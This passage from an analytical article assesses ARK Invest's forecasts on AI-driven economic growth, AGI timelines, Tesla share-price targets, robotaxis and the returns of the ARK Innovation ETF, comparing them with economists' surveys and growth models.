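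The timing does not fit the forecast either. In his talk, Winton places investment in humanoids "into the 2030s". Big Ideas 2026 suggests that Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, could reach human-level performance around 2030. Even if the household example came true in full, most of the growth would arrive after the year for which ARK predicts 7.3%. Robotaxis, which already carry passengers, would have to provide much more of the acceleration before then.

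### What economists expect

Most economists expect AI to raise growth by much less than ARK does. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compiles 14 estimates of AI's effect on growth, some for the United States, some for Europe and some for the world. Twelve are between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points a year, and the other two are 18 and 30 points. ARK's growth forecast for 2030 is 4.2 points above the IMF's, a difference larger than the twelve lower estimates but much smaller than the other two.

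*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports a survey of economists, AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The survey covers only the United States. The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year in 2025–2029, and the other groups gave nearly the same answer.

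In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked what would happen if AI progressed rapidly, surpassing people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. In this scenario, robots can do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people, and just as cheaply and reliably. Economists gave the scenario a 14% chance.

It therefore includes most of what ARK assumes about household robot technology. Yet the median economist forecast growth of only 3.3% a year to 2030 and 3.5% in the late 2040s. AI experts forecast 3.7% and 5.3% for the same periods. The forecasts for the late 2040s are more informative because they allow two decades for people to buy and use the robots. Of these four forecasts, only the AI experts' 5.3% reaches the 5–6% that Winton expects from robots in American homes.

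Economists said they were cautious mainly because new technology spreads slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned aging populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some argued that spending on computers and data centers would not raise GDP until productivity improved, which contradicts Winton's claim that the investment itself will raise growth. In the rapid scenario, the median economist predicted that the share of American adults in the labor force would fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, while in Winton's example homeowners work more.

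The economists were far from certain. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario, they found a 10% chance of growth above 6.4% a year by 2030. The survey is also limited because its final sample has only 69 economists, who answered between October 2025 and February 2026, before many of the year's advances in AI.

The economists Moll and Imas, who have seen those advances, expect somewhat faster growth, but still less than ARK does. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think an explosion in its abilities has already begun. For advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, they consider 4–5% a year a reasonable baseline and growth above 10% extremely unlikely. They have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

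They accept that explosive growth is possible in theory. In a standard growth model, each additional machine adds less output than the last, because there are only so many workers to use the machines. If machines can replace the workers, that limit disappears and investment can keep raising output. The argument is about whether this will happen soon. Moll and Imas say that double-digit growth requires all of the following:

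- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI automates.
- Customers can afford the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

The condition about spending is the least obvious. When machines make a product very cheaply, people often spend a smaller share of their income on it and more on things machines cannot provide, such as land or personal attention. Those things then limit growth in the whole economy. This is also a problem for ARK's valuation of office work.

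Moll and Imas also recommend thinking about the size of the economy before its growth rate. Doubling incomes in 15 years takes growth of 4.7% a year. At ARK's 7.3%, an economy would nearly triple in that time. The comparison is not exact, because ARK forecasts world growth, which is usually faster than growth in rich countries. World growth is now about a percentage point higher than American growth. If that gap continued, growth of 4–5% in advanced economies might mean 5–6% for the world, which is below ARK's forecast but much closer to it than the IMF's forecast is.

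With its default settings, Epoch AI's GATE model produces far higher growth than ARK expects, reaching about 30% a year worldwide by 2035. In the model, investors buy computing power, which lets AI automate more tasks, and the extra output pays for more computing power. According to Cunningham's summary, growth can pass 20% when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) presents GATE as an attempt to bridge the gap between economists and AI researchers. The model's investors behave as if a single planner were making the best possible choices for the whole economy. Its recommended AI spending for 2025 alone is about $25 trillion, around 50 times what companies spent on data center systems that year. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, does not personally expect American growth to average 30% over the next decade. The economist Daron Acemoglu,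 a skeptic, expects AI to add less than 2% to American GDP in total over ten years.

ARK and these researchers show little sign of debating each other directly. Cunningham's list does not include ARK's forecast. Moll and Imas open by responding to predictions from people in the AI industry, such as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has said AI could raise growth to 10–15% a year.

### Growth so far

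American growth has fallen well short of Wood's latest short-term forecast. In January 2026, she predicted that it would approach 5% that year while inflation fell, possibly below zero (Mishra, 2026, *Cathie Wood Predicts 'Goldilocks' Boom In 2026*). The economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1% in the first quarter, according to CF Benchmarks, and 1.5% in the second, when inflation was 3.7%. To finish the year 5% larger than it began, it would have to grow at an annual rate of about 8% in the second half. Part of the inflation is due to a jump in oil prices after the Strait of Hormuz closed, which Wood could hardly have foreseen.

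World growth has stayed near 3%, about where the IMF expects it to be in 2030. If growth averages 3.2% over 2024–2026, it must average about 9.9% in 2027–2030 to meet ARK's 2024 forecast. Winton's more recent forecast, an average of 7% for the second half of the decade, would require about 8% over the same four years if growth in 2026 is 3.2%. Reaching 7.3% in 2030 alone would be easier, but growth would still have to rise by about one percentage point every year from 2027.

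## How have ARK's dated predictions turned out?

Nobody can score ARK's growth forecast until 2030, but some of its price targets for Tesla have come due, and Tesla now runs the robotaxi service those targets depend on. ARK's date for AGI is still in the future, but ARK also suggested that other forecasters would keep moving their AGI dates closer, which can be checked against later forecasts.

### The arrival of AGI

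ARK based its AGI forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. ARK's *Big Ideas 2024* (2024) charts how long Metaculus forecasters expected to wait for a general AI system. The average was 80 years before OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in 2020, then fell to 50, 34, 18 and finally 8 years as OpenAI and Google introduced more capable models.

ARK extended the chart with two lines. One assumes that the latest forecast is "well-tuned", so the wait shrinks by one year every year. Since the expected wait was eight years in January 2024, the date of ARK's data, this line puts AGI at the start of 2032. The other, labeled "If forecast error continues", assumes that forecasters will keep cutting the expected wait as sharply as before, which would bring AGI several years sooner.

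How much sooner depends on the choice of axis, as it does in ARK's growth chart. The wait fell from 80 years to 8 in about three and a half years. A straight line through those two points reaches a wait of one year in early 2027 on ARK's logarithmic axis, but reaches zero in mid-2024 on a linear axis.

Others had already tried this kind of extrapolation. One online commenter used only Metaculus forecasts made from 2022 onward. The expected date of AGI was moving 16 years closer every year in that period, and the commenter calculated that AGI would arrive on October 31, 2023. One person replied with a warning that the choice of model can determine the conclusion. Another thought the forecasters might have made one large revision in early 2022 and changed little since.

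There is also a theoretical objection. If D(t) is the average date a forecaster expects at time t, then for a forecaster who uses all the available information

E[D(t+1) | information at t] = D(t)

where E means the average over everything that might happen next. In other words, good forecasters cannot predict the direction of their own revisions. If they knew that next year they would expect AGI five years earlier, they should move the date now. The rule holds exactly for averages and only roughly for medians, which Metaculus usually reports.

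ARK's implied reply is that the Metaculus forecasters were biased. If they were slow to accept how fast AI was improving, an outsider could predict their next revision even though they could not. Four large revisions in the same direction are only weak evidence of this. If earlier and later dates were equally likely each time, four in a row would still go the same way one time in eight. These four also had a common cause, the success of large language models. If the forecasters have fully accounted for that success, they have no reason to expect another surprise.

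Later forecasts count against ARK's second line. If the forecast wait had kept shrinking at the earlier pace, it would have been about four years by December 2024, but the median forecast was then 2031, six or seven years away. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by 80,000 Hours, reports that the median later moved about two years further off within a year. So the forecasters did not keep making the same error, and the "well-tuned" line has predicted their forecasts better.

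It is still unclear when AGI will arrive, and it could come sooner than the forecasters expect. In May 2022, Wood predicted a breakthrough within 6 to 12 years, which means between 2028 and 2034.

The answer also depends on the test. As ARK summarizes the Metaculus criteria, a single system must do all of the following:

- Pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges question it and try to tell it from a person.
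- Do well on a broad test of knowledge and logic.
- Follow instructions to assemble a complicated model car.

Current AI models easily meet the knowledge requirement. Chatbots have passed short Turing tests, but a two-hour test with judges determined to expose the machine is much harder. Building the model car requires a capable robot, and 80,000 Hours notes that robotics lags behind other kinds of AI. It considers the definition too strict, since an AI could do remote office jobs or help with research without being able to build anything. It also considers it too loose, because a system could pass without being able to manage long projects or have new scientific ideas.

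Another weakness of the chart is that ARK's analysts derived both lines from forecasts for a weaker benchmark and converted them into estimates for the full test. Longterm Wiki has an undated copy of a Metaculus page that shows an estimate of April 2028 for "weakly general" AI, evidently the weaker benchmark. If forecasters expected even that milestone only in 2028, they were far from accepting ARK's faster line.

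### Tesla's share price

ARK's forecasts for Tesla are easier to score. The firm publishes a model of Tesla's finances and runs it a million times, varying inputs such as factory costs and the year robotaxis launch (a Monte Carlo simulation). ARK's price target is the average result. A quarter of the results fall below its "bear" case and a quarter above its "bull" case.

The table shows ARK's targets for Tesla since 2021. Those for 2025 and 2026 come from *ARK’s Expected Value For Tesla In 2026* (Keeney, 2022). The next two come from *ARK’s Expected Value For Tesla In 2027* (ARK Invest, 2023) and *ARK’s Expected Value For Tesla In 2029* (Keeney, Korus and Maguire, 2024). *Cathie Wood's ARK Now Sees Tesla at $4,400 a Share by 2031* (Ehsan, 2026) reports the latest, from October 2026. Tesla split each share into three in August 2022, so the table shows the first two targets, originally $3,000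 and $4,600, divided by three.

| Published | Target year | Target price | Robotaxi assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2025 | $1,000 | No launch at all in the pessimistic case |
| 2022 | 2026 | $1,533 | Launch around 2024; 60% of Tesla's value |
| 2023 | 2027 | $2,000 | Launch in late 2024; 67% of value |
| 2024 | 2029 | $2,600 | Launch in late 2025; nearly 90% of value |
| 2026 | 2031 | $4,400 | 8.1 million robotaxis deployed by 2031; 80% of value |

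The 2025 target was far too high. Tesla ended that year at about $450, less than half of what ARK had predicted.

The target for 2026 is on course for a bigger miss. Tesla closed at $368 on October 19, and its highest price in the previous year was $499. The shares would have to more than quadruple by the end of December to reach $1,533. The October price was also 62% below ARK's bear case, which is $967 after adjusting for the split. Tesla's shares had risen about 11% in the four and a half years since ARK published the forecast, from a split-adjusted price of about $333.

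The other targets are not due yet, but they look difficult to meet. Tesla's shares would have to rise more than fivefold from the October price by the end of 2027 to meet the target set in 2023, and about 84% a year through 2029 to meet the one set in 2024. Investors who bought when ARK published those forecasts have still done well, because the shares cost $184 in April 2023 and $170 in June 2024. ARK was right that Tesla was undervalued on those dates, but it greatly overestimated by how much.

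An earlier forecast went much better. In 2018 Wood predicted that Tesla's shares would reach $4,000 within five years, or about $267 after two later splits. They passed that level in January 2021, before any of the targets in the table.

The late arrival of robotaxis explains only part of the shortfall. ARK's example of a bear case for 2026 had Tesla making $372 billion a year in revenue from electric car sales. In the second quarter of 2026, Tesla's revenue from car sales was $20 billion, or about $80 billion at an annual rate. That is about the same as in 2023, though ARK's 2024 model had production growing 45% a year after 2024.

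These misses also show that ARK's bear cases are a poor guide to risk. The simulation varies dozens of inputs within ranges that ARK chooses. In the 2022 model, for example, even the worst case allowed Tesla to increase production by up to 20% a year. Running the model a million times measures the uncertainty within those ranges very precisely, but cannot correct ranges that are too optimistic. In June 2024, the bear case for 2029 was $2,000 a share, almost 12 times Tesla's price at the time.

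In that 2024 model, Keeney and colleagues estimated that Tesla would be worth about $350 a share in 2029 if it never launched a robotaxi network. Tesla traded close to that price in October 2026, but this was 159 times expected earnings, which reflects high hopes for new businesses. Its car business is also much smaller than ARK assumed. The similar prices therefore don't show that investors now expect no robotaxis.

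### Robotaxis

ARK predicted launch dates more accurately than share prices. In 2022 and 2023 it expected Tesla to launch a robotaxi service in 2024, and in June 2024 it moved the date to late 2025. Tesla was carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, by September 2025, with a human operator on board, according to Axios' *Musk* (2025). Whether ARK's last estimate was slightly early or slightly late depends on whether a car with an operator counts as a robotaxi.

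ARK overestimated the size of the service. By its second-quarter results call in 2026, Tesla had driven just over 380,000 miles without a supervisor, across six cities in two states. Even at $3 a mile, revenue from those miles would have been little more than $1 million. ARK's examples for 2026 put robotaxi revenue at $51 billion in the bear case and $486 billion in the bull case.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, is far ahead of Tesla. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's cars had covered more than 270 million driverless miles by June, about 700 times Tesla's figure, and were giving more than half a million rides a week. But California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November after several entered a construction closure, and the company paused driverless freeway trips nationwide.

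ARK had expected Tesla to beat Waymo because Tesla had more data. In 2023 it pointed out that Tesla customers drove over a million miles a day with Full Self-Driving (FSD), the company's driver-assistance software, while Waymo had driven about a million miles in total with nobody behind the wheel. A year later ARK estimated that Tesla was collecting data 110 times as fast as Waymo. It also calculated that a Tesla using FSD was about five times safer than one driven by a person.

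But a person supervises FSD and can take over when it makes a mistake. The accident rate therefore measures the driver and the software together, and is weak evidence of how safely the software would drive alone. ARK warned in 2023 that drivers might switch FSD off in the most difficult moments, which would make its record look better. Waymo had driven far fewer miles at the time, but those miles tested driving without a person ready to take over, as a robotaxi must.

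ARK has not lowered its expectations. In Big Ideas 2026, it forecast that robotaxi businesses could be worth $34 trillion by 2030 and put Tesla's costs 50% below Waymo's. In its October model, ARK attributes Tesla's advantage to using each car heavily, making most of the system itself, and relying on cameras, according to EconoTimes' *ARK Invest Assigns 80% of Tesla's 2031 Enterprise Value to Robotaxis* (2026). Tesla's service is still too small to show whether Tesla can achieve those costs.

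In the model, Tesla deploys 8.1 million robotaxis by 2031 and earns $753 billion a year from rides. If all of them were still running, each would have to earn about $93,000 a year. That is roughly $1 a mile under Winton's assumption that a robotaxi covers eight times as many miles as a private American car. Building the cars may also be feasible, since Tesla sold 1.8 million cars in 2023 and would need to make about 1.6 million robotaxis a year.

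Getting permission to run the cars and developing software that can drive them safely are bigger obstacles. Tesla needs approval state by state, and in October it was still waiting for approval of FSD in China and Europe. Musk has said the cars should ideally be 99.999999% reliable. ARK says the main risk to its forecast is a slower rollout, including delays by regulators. It also says Tesla considers the next major version of FSD, due in late 2026, necessary for expanding the service.

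The delay also matters for ARK's growth forecast, which depends on robotaxis spreading quickly before 2030. Waymo could supply part of that growth even if Tesla does not, but its half a million rides a week are still a tiny part of world transport.

### The ARK Innovation ETF

ARK's flagship fund has earned good returns since its launch, but investors could have done better with an ordinary index fund. According to the data site Total Real Returns, $10,000 invested on October 31, 2014 had grown to about $40,600 by November 13, 2026, or 12.4% a year. The fund has been unusually volatile. The same investment fell 81%, from about $83,500 at its peak in February 2021 to about $15,900 at its low in December 2022. It has since grown to about two and a half times its low, but is still worth only about half its peak value.

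The comparison with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, depends on the end date. In October 2024, ten years after launch, ARK's fund had returned 10.2% a year and an S&P 500 fund 13.2%, according to Benzinga. Strong returns in 2025 nearly closed the gap, and by August 12, 2026 the annual returns were 13.3% and 14.0%. ARK's fund then lost 7% by mid-November.

Between 2015 and 2025, the fund beat the S&P 500 in seven of eleven calendar years, but it trails the index overall because of how losses compound. An investment that falls 81% has to grow more than fivefold to recover.

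The Nasdaq-100 is a fairer comparison for a fund that specializes in innovation, because technology companies dominate the index. From ARK's launch to April 14, 2026, a Nasdaq-100 fund returned 14.8% a year after inflation, while ARK's fund returned 9.7%.

Many of ARK's investors did worse than the fund because they bought late. Morningstar's *These 15 Funds Cost Investors Billions Over the Past Decade* estimates that shareholders together lost $5.0 billion over the ten years to the end of 2025, even though the fund's return was positive. Morningstar calculated the loss by subtracting the money investors had added, net of withdrawals, from the growth in the fund's assets. Investors put in about $14.1 billion during 2020, the fund's best year, and 2021. The fund then lost 67% in 2022, its worst year. Morningstar's previous study had put shareholders' total loss at $7.0 billion.

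These returns are a weak test of ARK's technology forecasts. A share price reflects what investors expect, so shares in a fast-growing company can fall if investors had expected even faster growth. Expectations were high in early 2021. ARK's fund also holds companies that have little to do with AI forecasts, such as the gene-editing firm CRISPR Therapeutics.

An investor can also be right about a technology and choose the wrong company. In 2022, ARK based a forecast of a huge expansion in AI computing on Nvidia's chips. ARK sold the last Nvidia shares in its Innovation ETF in January 2023, soon after ChatGPT launched. Nvidia's share price more than tripled that year as AI companies rushed to buy its chips.
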